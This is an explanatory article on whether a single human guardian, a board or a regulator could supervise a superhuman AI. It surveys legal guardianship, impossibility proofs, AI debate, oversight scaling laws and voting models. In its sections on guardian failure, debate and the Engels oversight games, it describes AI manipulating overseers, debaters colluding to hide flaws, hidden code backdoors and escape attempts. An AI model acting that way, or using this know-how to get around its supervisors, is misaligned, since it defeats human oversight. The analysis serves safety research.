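# Can one human supervise a far more capable AI? Guardians, advisory boards and regulators

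## The idea of a human guardian for an AI

A human guardian for an artificial intelligence (AI) is one named person responsible for supervising one particular AI system. The guardian finds out what the system does, decides whether that is acceptable, and corrects or stops the system when it is not. Some writers call this person a steward. Part of the idea's appeal is legal, because a guardian gives people harmed by the AI someone to complain to and a court someone to summon.

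How well a guardian could supervise an AI depends on how capable the AI is. A guardian who supervises a program that sorts invoices can redo its work by hand. Several companies want to build AI that surpasses human thinking in every domain, often called superintelligence. No such system exists yet, but nobody could redo the work of one. An overseer is any person or body that supervises an AI, and the capability gap is how far the AI exceeds its overseer at the supervised tasks.

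An advisory board or a regulator could share the guardian's work. An advisory board advises or checks the guardian or the developer, with or without the power to stop the AI. A regulator is a public body with legal power to inspect, order changes or punish. It isn't clear that either would make up for what a single guardian lacks, since an AI capable enough to mislead one person might also mislead a committee.

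### Guardians and owners

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes guarding an AI from owning one. The paper, by researchers at Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto, treats legal personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society can split up and assign separately. Before arguing for this view, it considers a simpler rule under which every AI that operates legally must have an identifiable human or company as its owner or guardian.

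On their account, an owner holds rights over a thing, usually including the right to sell, alter or destroy it. A guardian owes a ward a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act for the ward's benefit, which they compare with the duty a board of directors owes its corporation. Replacing ownership with guardianship also changes the AI from property into a limited sort of person, and the guardian manages its affairs and deals with the law for it.

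This legal definition fits supervision awkwardly. A legal guardian works for the ward, whereas someone who supervises an AI does so mainly to protect everyone the AI might harm. A guardian with a strict duty to the AI might even have grounds to resist an order to shut it down. An owner may switch off or rewrite the system but may have little duty to do so, while a guardian has the duty but only the powers that the owner or the law grants. A guardian who is to supervise an AI would therefore need the owner's power to stop it and a duty as strict as a legal guardian's, but owed to the public.

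Leibo and colleagues doubt that having an owner or a guardian would be enough. Either may escape liability by telling a court that they neither controlled nor foresaw the decision that caused the damage. The human may also disappear. Leibo and colleagues imagine an AI that earns enough to pay for its own servers, runs for years after its owner's death, and then harms somebody. They call an AI whose guardian has disappeared an "orphan". Society still has to deal with its obligations, but nobody is left to answer for them. Some owners will disappear on purpose, behind shell companies or decentralised networks. An AI with a legitimate purpose could also be left without an owner. For example, one that people trust to settle a certain kind of dispute could outlive its owner, work well for a long time, and become harmful only when it or the world around it changes.

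Their remedy is to give the AI itself a default legal status, so that a court has something to act against. The idea comes from maritime law, under which a court can arrest a ship and sell it to pay a judgment if the owners don't appear. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, argues against giving AI this status now. He warns that developers could use the artificial person to avoid liability, and that a judgment against a person that owns nothing would have no practical effect. He would rather keep humans answerable through traceable code, strict duties of oversight and financial security against possible harm.

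*Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (Brensing, 2026), by an independent researcher with an AI-rights project, takes the other side. Brensing argues that naming a responsible human works only while human control is real, even if indirect. Once a system pursues goals and adapts on its own, the responsibility becomes a formality, held by someone who no longer makes the decisions. Brensing concludes that AI systems need a form of legal personhood. One can reject that conclusion and still accept the premise, which matters more for guardianship. A guardian who cannot supervise the AI is merely someone to blame. Lawsuits and seized funds also come after the harm, so for an AI that could do very large or irreversible harm, the guardian's ability to supervise it matters more than who pays.

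### The Whanganui River

Leibo and colleagues take their example of a non-human ward from New Zealand. The *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Act 2017* declared the Whanganui River a legal person under the name Te Awa Tupua. Because a river cannot sign a contract or appear in court, the Act also created an office, Te Pou Tupua, to act and speak for it. The sections that establish the office call it the river's "human face" and do not use the word guardian, but the duties are recognisably a guardian's. Its holders must act in the river's interests and protect its health and well-being.

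Two people hold the office together. The iwi (Māori tribes) with interests in the river nominate one, and the Minister for the Environment nominates the other on behalf of the Crown. Each side must tell the other whom it plans to nominate and invite comment. The two sides then appoint both people jointly, and must consider whether the pair can do the job together. The office-holders look after the riverbed land that the Crown transferred to the river, run a fund, and must set up ways of reporting to the iwi. The Auditor-General audits them. They are not personally liable when they act in good faith within their role.

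An advisory group, Te Karewao, supports the office-holders. It normally has three members: one from the trust that represents Whanganui Iwi, one from the other iwi with interests in the river, and one from the local councils. When the office-holders deal with a single part of the river, the iwi and hapū (kin groups within an iwi) of that part add a member. Te Karewao has the same duty to act in the river's interests, and the sections that create it give it no veto. A separate group of up to 17 people handles strategy. The councils, the head of the conservation department and an electricity company are among those who appoint its members, and the regional council appoints one person to represent tourism interests.

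New Zealand chose two people, so this case is not a precedent for a single guardian. For a mountain, Taranaki Maunga, it gave the authority to a board of eight, half appointed by Māori tribes and half by the government, according to *Koskoca dağı insan yerine koydular* in the Turkish newspaper Sözcü.

The river arrangement solves part of the orphan problem. RNZ's *Crown and iwi appoint new ‘face and voice’ of Whanganui River* reports that when Dame Tariana Turia, one of the first two office-holders, stepped down, her colleague Turama Hawira stayed on and the nominators appointed Keria Ponga to replace her. An office with two holders and a fixed way of replacing them continues when one holder dies or resigns, but it would not help with an owner who hides on purpose.

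The office has narrow powers. Nobody needs its consent to use the river's water, although some uses of the riverbed may require consent, and Parliament did not change existing private property rights. Officials whose decisions affect the river must take its legal status into account but keep their discretion. *The limits of legal personhood* (Simon, 2026) objects that the river becomes a legal subject only through human proxies while the state keeps the power to decide. Simon's concern is Māori sovereignty, but the point about power applies to any guardian. A guardian appointed by an AI developer would have whatever access and authority the developer chose to give, and the developer could withdraw them.

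It is hard to tell so far how much the office has achieved. Te Ao Māori News' *Yale researcher studies impact of Whanganui River's legal personhood* (2026) describes interviews that Raffaele Sindoni, a doctoral candidate, held with about 40 people, including farmers, councillors, lawyers and leaders of hapū. His preliminary finding is that people are slowly changing how they understand their responsibilities to the river. That is encouraging for the river, whose guardians have to protect it from people, but an AI's guardian would mostly have to prevent the AI from harming people.

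### A ward more capable than its guardian

Ordinary guardianship assumes that the guardian is more capable than the ward. An adult looks after a child, or another adult who has lost the ability to make decisions, and a court can remove a guardian who does it badly. Some rivers also have legal guardians, but a river cannot make plans or persuade its guardians of anything. With a highly capable AI, the ward is the more capable of the two. It might know more than the guardian about every matter the guardian has to rule on, and might also predict what the guardian will fail to notice.

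The corporate board is a closer comparison than the child or the river, since directors supervise an organisation that can do far more than any of them alone. But a corporation, as Chesterman points out, is an aggregation of humans, and its decisions trace back to particular people. Directors can question those people, compare their accounts, and hear from the ones who are unhappy. An AI, by contrast, may be opaque even to its creators. Chesterman suggests that the legal question may one day be reversed, becoming whether AI systems "will recognize us".

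In political theory, "guardian" has an older and opposite meaning. Robert Dahl's *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989) uses "guardianship" for rule by a minority with superior knowledge and virtue, an idea Dahl traces to Plato's *Republic* and argues against. In this sense, a superhuman AI would be the candidate for guardian and humans would be its wards. Dahl objects that knowledge alone does not qualify anyone to rule, because a ruler must also be disposed to seek the good of the ruled. That objection fairly explains why people want a human in charge of such an AI.

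*Designing AI Systems That Obey Our Laws and Values* (2016), by Amitai Etzioni and Oren Etzioni, uses the word in yet another way. Its "AI Guardians" are programs that check whether other programs have strayed from their guidelines and correct those that have. A human guardian could well use such programs, which is called AI-assisted supervision, but would then need some reason to trust them.

### Monitoring, judging and policing

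The guardian's job has three parts. Monitoring means finding out what the AI has done or is about to do. Judging means deciding whether that is acceptable. Policing means correcting, restricting or stopping the AI once the guardian has found a fault.

A wide capability gap most damages the guardian's ability to judge what the AI is doing. Software can log all of the AI's actions, and a person can cut its network connection without understanding how it works, as long as the AI has not tampered with the log or the connection. But a guardian who cannot tell harmful actions from harmless ones gains little from a complete log and will not know when to disconnect the AI.

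Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, divide supervision differently, by when it happens and at what level. They use "control" only for operational measures that act before or while the system runs, such as a hard limit on what it may do. "Oversight" covers policy and governance, as well as any supervision after the event, such as reviewing past decisions. They add that oversight meant to prevent harm also needs control. If the developer holds all the controls, a guardian who monitors and judges the system can only report problems and rely on the developer to act.

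Manheim and Homewood argue that a human who supervises a system in real time must understand the system and its outputs, and must be able to step in before the damage happens. Fuel injection in a car engine runs too fast for a person to step in. Changes that an AI makes to a large computer program do not meet the first condition, because even the program's developers often cannot foresee what a change will do. Where the conditions do not hold, a human who approves each step supplies only a "veneer of human oversight". They complain that European Union law presumes, without giving evidence, that such oversight is effective.

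They give two reasons why human reviewers miss mistakes: reviewers are fallible, or they lack the understanding needed to recognise that kind of mistake. Further review helps only with fallibility. If that is right, ten people who each slip now and then will catch more mistakes than one person does, but ten people who all lack the same piece of knowledge will pass the same bad plan. Adding members to an advisory board would then do little about a wide capability gap, unless the new members understood something the others did not.

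### How a guardian can fail

An overwhelmed guardian cannot keep up because the AI does too much, acts too fast, or does things that are too hard to follow. Outsiders can spot this fairly easily, because requests pile up or the guardian starts to approve everything.

Manipulation is harder to see. It means getting an overseer to approve something by deceiving them or working around their judgement. An AI might summarise a harmful plan so that it sounds harmless, or split it into steps that each look routine. The guardian could then approve the plan after reading every page and asking sensible questions, and the record would suggest careful oversight.

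A guardian can also be disloyal and use the AI for their own ends or an employer's, even if they understand it well. This risk is the main reason to divide the job among several people.

A remedy for one of these failures can make another worse. An overwhelmed guardian needs help, probably from other AI systems, but each assistant gives someone or something another way to mislead the guardian. Broader powers to act quickly would help a guardian who is struggling to keep up, but would make a disloyal guardian more dangerous.

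### How wide the gap is now

Two reports from September 2026 give an idea of the present gap, and they point in different directions.

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems maintained by the research organisation Epoch AI. When Epoch launched it in July 2025, the best AI score was about 5%. By September 2026, as the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems. It then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that it no longer distinguishes between the strongest systems. The problems come from many specialities, so probably no single mathematician could match that score, and a lone guardian would be badly outclassed at this kind of work. Solutions to these problems are much easier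 to check than to find because the problems have definite answers, but much of what a guardian has to judge can't be checked against a known answer.

The other report concerns longer and messier work. Over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's AI agents completed successfully still needed human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. (An agent is an AI system that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor.) People were still contributing something that the agents lacked, but the figure doesn't show whether they could have supervised the agents well. It covers only tasks that succeeded, and it doesn't separate cases where humans caught errors from cases where they just supplied a missing file or a permission.

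The gap is therefore uneven. A guardian appointed today would supervise a system that is far ahead of any one person on some tasks but still depends on people for others, and would have to know which tasks are which. That knowledge would soon be out of date. The rise from about 5% to 97.6% took fourteen months, less than half the three-year term of the Whanganui River's office-holders.

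## Formal arguments on a weaker supervisor and a stronger system

Nobody can yet test a guardian against a superhuman AI, but people can prove theorems about weak supervisors and strong systems. Some of these theorems rule out a perfect supervisor, while others describe how a weak judge can check a far stronger system's work with very little effort. The results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions, and how well a guardian could supervise such an AI depends on which assumptions would hold in practice.

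### The undecidability argument

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argue in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016) that nobody could build a perfect safety check for a superintelligent AI. They start from the halting problem, which is to determine whether a computer program will finish or run forever on a given input. In the 1930s Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed that this problem is undecidable, meaning that no general procedure can solve it for every program and every input.

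The proof assumes that a perfect checker exists and derives a contradiction. Given any program and input, this checker determines in finite time whether running the program will harm humans. For any program T, one can write a new program that first runs T in isolation and then does something harmful. The new program harms people exactly when T finishes, so the checker could tell whether any T finishes. That would solve the halting problem, which no program can do, so the perfect checker cannot exist. To apply the result to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that the AI can run any program, on inputs as complex as the state of the world, and has at least one harmful action available.

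The theorem would hold even if the supervisor were more intelligent than the AI, because no computer, however powerful, can solve the halting problem. So a guardian with AI assistants would have no perfect checker either. The theorem also covers ordinary software. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that people run billions of programs without any formal guarantee of safety and that this has worked well enough. They doubt that it would work as well for a superintelligence, but that doubt is not part of the proof.

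The result also depends on a strict definition of containment, in which the supervisor must stop every harmful program and let every harmless one run. A guardian could drop the second requirement and refuse anything not shown to be harmless. No theorem rules this out, though it would block some useful work, perhaps a lot of it.

A result about all possible programs also doesn't settle the case of one designed system. No method can decide for every program whether it finishes, but a program that prints one line and stops clearly does. Engineers can also write a program so that they can prove things about it, a practice called formal verification, which they have used for train scheduling. Alfonseca and colleagues reply that these methods work only for narrow classes of programs, whereas a superintelligence would be written in a general-purpose language and would take in the whole world as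 input. Even small programs can be hard to analyze; in 2016, experts believed that about 40 tiny machines, each with only five internal states, would run forever, but they could not prove it.

The reply is only partly convincing, since people can also use a general-purpose language to write programs simple enough to verify. It is stronger when an AI writes and runs its own new programs, because each one is a new case for the guardian. Defining harm is also a problem. Alfonseca and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that someone could write down a perfectly reliable set of rules, which nobody can do today.

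### The claim that AI is uncontrollable

In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) makes the broader claim that people cannot fully control advanced AI by any means. He considers the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, because a solution to it would also cover easier cases. But if control is impossible in the worst case, it may still be possible in easier ones.

Yampolskiy distinguishes four kinds of control with the example of a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a highway. Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe place. Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to a rest stop. Under delegated control, it stops at the gym without being told to, because it believes the passenger would benefit from a workout.

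He offers a paradox against explicit control: if someone orders the AI to "Disobey!", it disobeys whether or not it follows the order. Under delegated control, he argues, the AI makes all the decisions, so people have no control, and they are also unsafe if its values differ from theirs. The two kinds of control in between trade some safety for some control.

The paradox shows only that no agent can carry out every sentence phrased as an order, which is also true of a soldier. A guardian never needs to give a self-contradictory order, and orders such as "stop" or "show me the log" are not contradictory. The trade-off is more serious, because a self-driving car that interprets orders sensibly must have some freedom to depart from them.

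Yampolskiy's formal conclusion is that people cannot have both safety and control with 100% certainty, which is a narrower claim than "uncontrollable" suggests. He accepts that someone can fully verify a simple program that plays tic-tac-toe. He also accepts that people could trade some of an AI's capability for some control, and that the resulting system could be very beneficial at limited risk. But he holds that partial safety isn't enough where a failure could end humanity. That is a judgement about how much risk to accept, which a proof can't settle.

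Yampolskiy also cites Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's proof that any regulator that is both as successful and as simple as possible must be a model of the system it regulates. He infers that people cannot control a superintelligence, since they cannot model one. But the theorem concerns the best possible regulator, and cruder ones often suffice. A thermostat keeps a room warm without a model of the weather. A guardian might likewise keep an AI within fixed limits without being able to predict its thinking, as long as the AI can't get around those limits.

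Yampolskiy quotes a reply from Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter, who agree that controlling a far more intelligent system might be nearly impossible if it were trying to escape. They add that humans have the advantage of designing the system and choosing its goals. A guardian appointed after the AI is finished lacks that advantage unless the developer shares it. Yampolskiy's collection also includes the argument that even if one system is provably safe, somebody can alter a copy or build a different system without the safeguards and distribute it widely. A guardian of a single AI could not prevent that, so the task would fall to a regulator.

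### Checking an answer and finding one

The optimistic arguments start from the fact that many tasks, like the FrontierMath problems, are easier to check than to do. A beginner at the board game Go could not choose moves for a champion, but can count the score at the end and see who won.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a way to extend this advantage to answers that a person could not check alone. In a debate, two AIs give their answers and take turns to argue, and a human judge picks the winner. Training rewards each AI for winning, so each has a reason to point out any flaws it finds in its opponent's answer.

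To study what debate could achieve in theory, "AI Safety via Debate" replaces the human judge with a computer program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. Alone, the program can answer the class of questions called P. If it only has to check an answer and evidence supplied by an AI, it can handle NP, which includes many puzzles whose solutions are easy to confirm once found. With two perfect debaters and enough turns, it can handle PSPACE, the class of questions a computer can settle with an amount of memory that is also polynomial in the question's length, even if the computation takes exponentially long.

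A debate can settle how many prime numbers there are up to some limit without the judge counting them. Alice claims a total, along with separate totals for the lower and upper halves of the range. If her overall total is wrong but the two halves add up to it, at least one half must be wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and Bob again points to the wrong part. For limits up to about a million, twenty rounds reduce the dispute to a single number. The judge only has to check Alice's addition and whether that number is prime.

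Irving and colleagues call these results analogies, because real AIs are not perfect debaters and real judges are not programs. Their proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they say has to be tested in each setting. In their own test, the judge was a weak image classifier, and the debaters could show it only four or six pixels of a handwritten digit. Debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 48.2% to 85.2% with four pixels, and from 59.4% to 88.9% with six. The experiments on people checking AI work address how well humans judge.

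### Later theorems on debate

The 2018 theorem gave both debaters unlimited computing power. With limited power, an honest debater might lose because refuting a lie takes too long. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed debates in which the honest side can always win with a polynomial amount of work, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements also stays constant however long the task is. In their example, a model drafts legal contracts that are too long for an expert to read in full each time. After a debate, the expert would read only a small, fixed number of sentences.

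The theorem holds only if the AI can write out its reasoning in steps that people could have judged correct, given enough time and care. A superhuman AI might reach conclusions that nobody could break down in this way. The scheme also uses human judgements only during training. Once the AI is in use, the scheme accepts its output unless the opposing AI objects, so a guardian who relied on it would be trusting the opposing AI most of the time.

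*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) notes that the efficient protocols solve a narrower class of problems than the original proposal. It also addresses the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a dishonest debater may produce a long argument with a flaw so well hidden that the honest debater can't find it. The paper sets out conditions under which a debate still works despite this problem.

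Two papers from 2026 examine how much the judge has to do and whether a second debater is necessary. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures how many bits of a debate the judge must read. Alice writes out every step of a computation, and Bob either accepts it or points to one faulty step. The judge reads which step Bob chose, that step's result and its two inputs. For a computation with s steps, this takes at most log₂(s) + 3 bits, so a computation of about a million steps needs at most 23. The amount of reading grows so slowly that a guardian's limited time might not be the main obstacle. But the theorem again assumes all-powerful debaters, and the judge must make no mistake on the step Bob points to.

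In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that debate needs two AIs of equal ability, with the right incentives, one of which tells the truth. In their protocols, a single untrusted AI has to prove its answer to a weak verifier, who can consult a human expert or a database only rarely. Earlier work had shown that no such protocol could work for every computation, because some results depend on every one of the expert's answers, so the verifier would have to check them all. Chen, Kalai and Xi give protocols that work for two kinds of computation. In one, the expert or database has a particular algebraic structure. In the other, the result stays the same even if a small fraction of the expert's answers are wrong, so spot checks are enough.

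Spot checks work for many tasks, but they are bad at catching a single harmful step in a long plan, which is a guardian's worst problem. If one of the 10,000 steps in an AI's plan is harmful, the plan is unsafe, yet 100 random checks have a 1% chance of finding that step. In a debate, the opposing AI could point it out, though it might miss the step or choose not to report it.

### What the debaters must not do

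Debate depends on the two AIs opposing each other. The rules make one side's win the other's loss, so neither gains by helping its opponent, provided that the debaters care about nothing beyond the debate. If both would prefer weaker supervision, each might ignore the other's most dangerous flaws and argue about trivial ones. The judge would see a lively argument and couldn't tell that the debaters were holding back. The theorems about debate assume that the debaters don't cooperate in this way.

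Debate also requires that the AI's work can be framed as a contest. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) concedes that few problems start out as two-player zero-sum games. When an AI acts in the world instead of answering questions, Irving and colleagues would hold a separate debate about each action. They add that a debate is useless if the debaters can lie about the facts they reveal. For example, two AIs cannot usefully debate the result of a coin toss if nobody shows the coin. For debate to work, a guardian would therefore need good monitoring, with records that neither debater could falsify.

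### A model of the capability gap

The theorems about debate describe what is possible with perfect players. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, instead estimate how often a weaker overseer would succeed. They treat supervision as a game that a weaker AI, the overseer, plays against a stronger AI that tries to evade it. Each side has a rating on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. The overseer's chance of winning is

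1 / (1 + 10^((E − O)/400))

where E is the rating of the AI at evading supervision and O is the overseer's rating at catching it. With equal ratings the overseer wins half the time. An overseer 400 points behind wins one game in eleven, or 9.1%.

Engels and colleagues relate a player's skill at a particular task to its general ability with a curve in three phases. Below a certain level of general ability, a player can't do the task at all, as a toddler can't play chess, and small improvements make no difference. Above that level, skill rises in a straight line with general ability, then levels off when there is nothing more to gain. Two perfect tic-tac-toe players, for example, always draw, however intelligent they are. Results from a simple counting game, which language models played by writing programs, roughly confirmed this shape. The upper limit would help a guardian, because an AI that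 had reached it would get no better at that task by becoming more intelligent.

The team then had language models play four games that imitate supervision. It also estimated the success of nested oversight, a chain in which a trusted system checks a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted checker of the next. The table gives success rates for a chain that spans 400 points of general ability with the best number of steps.

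| Game | The evading AI's task | The overseer's task | Nested success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Hide among five villagers and eliminate them | Identify it and vote it out | 13.5% |
| Debate | Argue for an assigned answer | Pick the correct answer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Hide a malicious function in a working program | Spot it | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Escape from a fictional AI company | Prevent the escape | 9.4% |

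Debate's 51.7% is by far the highest figure, but it is barely better than the 50% a judge would get by guessing at random. Encouragingly, stronger models in the debate games were better judges but not more persuasive debaters. In Backdoor Code, stronger models gained more as attackers than as overseers because more of their backdoors worked. A working backdoor from a strong model was no harder to detect than one from a weak model.

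Engels and colleagues used 14 models, all from early 2025 or before, with general ratings from 1103 (a small Llama model) to 1377 (a version of ChatGPT-4o). That range is only 274 points, so the team had to extend the fitted lines beyond its data to estimate rates for a 400-point gap. The estimates also assume that the lines never level off. No human took part, and nobody knows how many points separate a person from a superhuman AI. The models misbehaved because they were instructed to. The backdoors were often obvious to people, and role-playing an escape is very different from carrying one out. For the debate game, the team assumed that the debaters would not work together to deceive the judge.

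### When a chain of overseers helps

The formula is more useful for understanding nested oversight than for predicting whether it will succeed. Suppose the final AI is 400 points ahead of the first overseer in general ability, and each point of general ability adds one point of skill at both evading and catching. The task gap is the final AI's skill at evading minus the first overseer's skill at catching. Every step in the chain has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

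| Number of steps | Success if the task gap is 0 | Success if the task gap is 400 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 9.1% |
| 2 | 57.7% | 5.8% |
| 3 | 55.7% | 3.2% |

With a task gap of 0, the overseer can match an AI that is 400 points more capable overall. Splitting that distance into two steps puts the overseer 200 points ahead at each, which gives it a 76.0% chance of succeeding at each step and a 57.7% chance of succeeding at both. A third step makes each one easier but adds another chance to fail. With a task gap of 400, the overseer has no advantage over an AI of its own general level. It is then behind at every step, and each extra step lowers its chance of succeeding at all of them.

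So intermediate steps help only where the task gives the overseer more than a slight advantage. In this example, two steps beat one only if the overseer is at least 174 points better at catching than an AI of the same general ability is at evading. With a very large advantage, such as a general gap of 2,000 points and a task gap still at 0, two steps would succeed 99.4% of the time. But that assumes the overseer can match an AI 2,000 points more capable than itself, and whether it can is most of what a guardian would want to know.

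Supervision also has to keep succeeding. Engels and colleagues point out that if each round carries the same risk of permanently losing control, the chance of still being in control shrinks with every round. At a risk of 10% per round, it falls below half after seven rounds, and at 1%, after 69. For comparison, they cite a US limit for nuclear reactors of one case of core damage per 10,000 years of operation. None of the estimates for the four games comes close to that. In a chain, the human guardian also checks only the first and weakest AI, and relies on the rest of the chain for everything above it. Whether more overseers at the same level would do better depends on how independent their mistakes are, which the next section discusses.

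### When a guardian should step in

A guardian cannot watch everything, so some decisions must go without human attention. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models how the AI and the human determine which ones do. At every step, the AI chooses whether to act on its own or ask, and the human simultaneously chooses whether to trust it or oversee. The human can change the action or shut the system down only if the AI asks and the human has chosen to oversee. If the AI doesn't ask, its action goes ahead even if the human has chosen to oversee.

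One proof shows that, under two conditions, an AI that gains by asking less often cannot make the human worse off by doing so. The first condition is that the two are playing a potential game, in which any gain a player makes by changing its own behaviour raises a single shared score by the same amount. The second is that the human gets no separate benefit from being asked. An AI that gains by acting alone then raises the shared score, and the human's outcome rises or stays the same. The simplest way to meet both conditions is to give the AI and the human identical rewards, with a large penalty for unsafe actions and small penalties for asking and overseeing.

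In one simulation, the AI had to cross a grid with pools of lava that had not been there when it learned its route. The simulated human could recognise lava but did not know the best way across, and picked a random safe move when it intervened. The penalty was 50 and the two costs were 0.1 each, so, leaving later steps aside, human attention was worthwhile whenever the chance of an unsafe action was above 0.4%. After training, the pair avoided the lava completely and still reached the goal, with the human intervening on about 28% of steps. A supervisor who is worse at the task can therefore still make it safer, provided they can recognise danger.

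A second test used everyday office and household tasks, such as giving guests access to a smart lock. The AI learned to ask at 99.4% of the risky points and 3.9% of the safe ones. A language model played the human in this test too, so the result doesn't show how a person would behave.

Overman and Bayati designed the game for an AI that cooperates, and they leave deliberate evasion to other methods. They show that the guarantee weakens gradually as the interests of the AI and the human diverge. If the two sides' outcomes can differ by up to d, the AI's gain from acting alone has to exceed 2d before the human is sure to gain as well. Nobody would know how large d was for a superhuman AI. Somebody would also have to specify in advance which actions count as unsafe, and a guardian far less capable than the AI may be unable to do that.

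## Formal arguments on dividing supervision among several people

If a supervisor who is worse at the task can still make an AI safer by recognising danger, several supervisors might recognise more dangers. Whether they do depends on where they get their information and how they vote. A board can be far more reliable than a lone guardian, but under some conditions it is easier to mislead than one.

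### The jury theorem

The classic argument for a board is the jury theorem of the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. It applies to a group that votes by majority on a question with two possible answers, such as whether an AI's plan is safe. If each member is right more than half the time, and their mistakes are independent, a larger group is more likely to be right.

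Suppose each member of a seven-person board independently judges a plan correctly 70% of the time, and the board decides by majority vote. The chances of exactly four, five, six and seven correct votes are 22.7%, 31.8%, 24.7% and 8.2%, so the board is right 87.4% of the time, compared with 70% for a lone guardian of the same ability.

Condorcet's jury theorem implies that when each member is right less than half the time, adding members makes a majority vote less accurate. If manipulation cuts each member's accuracy to 40%, a majority vote of seven members is right only 29.0% of the time, and a vote of twenty-one only 17.4%, so a single guardian with 40% accuracy would do better than either board.

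Gradwohl, Heller and Hillman (2022), in *Social Media and Democracy*, show how a social media platform with a political agenda can overturn the jury theorem by manipulating what voters learn. Sometimes the platform can succeed only with information biased against the outcome it prefers, so a board could not safely infer an AI's goal from the slant of its briefings. Heese and Lauermann (2019), in *Persuasion and Information Aggregation in Elections*, prove a stronger result for large elections in which voters also have information of their own. A persuader who supplies additional information can achieve any outcome it likes, whatever the facts are, in some equilibrium (a pattern of voting in which nobody gains by changing only their own vote). The same election may have other equilibria in which the persuader fails, so manipulation is not certain to work.

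A board is much safer if the AI has to mislead its members one at a time. An AI that can fool one person defeats a lone guardian. If it fools one member of the board of seven, and each of the other six is still right 70% of the time, the majority is right 74.4% of the time. That falls to 52.8% with two members fooled and to 24.0% with three.

### One briefing for the whole board

Members of a board usually read the same briefing, and the AI or its developer may have written it. Suppose the briefing deceives everyone 30% of the time, and that otherwise each member is independently right 70% of the time. A lone guardian is then right 49% of the time overall (70% of 70%). A board of seven deciding by majority vote is right 87.4% of the time when the briefing isn't deceptive, which comes to 61% overall.

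| Number of members | Independent, each right 70% of the time | Manipulated, each right 40% of the time | Shared briefing deceives everyone 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 40.0% | 49.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 35.2% | 54.9% |
| 7 | 87.4% | 29.0% | 61.2% |
| 21 | 97.4% | 17.4% | 68.2% |

No board, however large, can exceed 70% in the last column, because extra members correct only the mistakes that members make independently. Expanding a board from seven members to twenty-one adds seven percentage points, while giving the board of seven an honest briefing would add 26.

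Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, make the same point about technical safeguards. If ten safeguards each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If their failures are perfectly correlated, they all fail together 10% of the time, and a single safeguard with a 1% failure rate would be better than all ten. Dung and Mai conclude that a technique that fails in different circumstances from the rest can be more valuable than a more reliable one that shares their weaknesses. By the same reasoning, a board might gain more from a mediocre member with a separate source of information than from an excellent one who reads the same briefing as everyone else.

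### Votes and vetoes

A majority vote treats letting a harmful action through and blocking a useful one as equally bad, but the first mistake may be far worse. A board could therefore let any single member halt an action. Suppose each of seven members independently misses a bad action 30% of the time and wrongly objects to a good one 10% of the time. The board would then let through only 0.02% of bad actions, but it would block 52% of good ones.

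The board could also require two or three objections. The last column of the table adds a shared briefing that makes every member miss the bad action 30% of the time.

| Rule | Bad actions missed | Good actions blocked | Bad actions missed with the shared briefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone guardian | 30.0% | 10.0% | 51.0% |
| Four of seven must object | 12.6% | 0.3% | 38.8% |
| Three of seven must object | 2.9% | 2.6% | 32.0% |
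| Two of seven must object | 0.4% | 15.0% | 30.3% |
| One of seven must object | 0.02% | 52.2% | 30.0% |

If board members judge independently, requiring three objections to block an action stops fewer good actions and lets fewer bad ones through than a lone guardian does. Letting any single member veto an action is justified only when a bad action would be catastrophic or when good actions can wait. If an AI proposes 10,000 actions and ten of them are bad, the single veto blocks about 5,200 good ones. The three-objection rule blocks about 260 and has roughly a one-in-four chance of letting through at least one of the ten bad ones.

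With the shared briefing, no voting rule reduces the share of missed bad actions below 30%. Under the single veto, adding an eighth member who relies on a separate source instead of the briefing would cut that share from 30% to 15%, even if that member caught only half of all bad actions. If the eighth member also relied on the briefing, the share would stay at 30%.

### True evidence that misleads a majority

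In the jury calculations, a board is deceived with a fixed probability. Economists have also modeled how a sender who wants a group's approval would choose what to show it, and in these models the sender often doesn't need to lie.

*Persuading Voters* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) studies a politician who designs a test of a proposal. The voters see the test's design and its result, but they can't run tests of their own. A board that relies on an AI for its evidence would be in a similar position.

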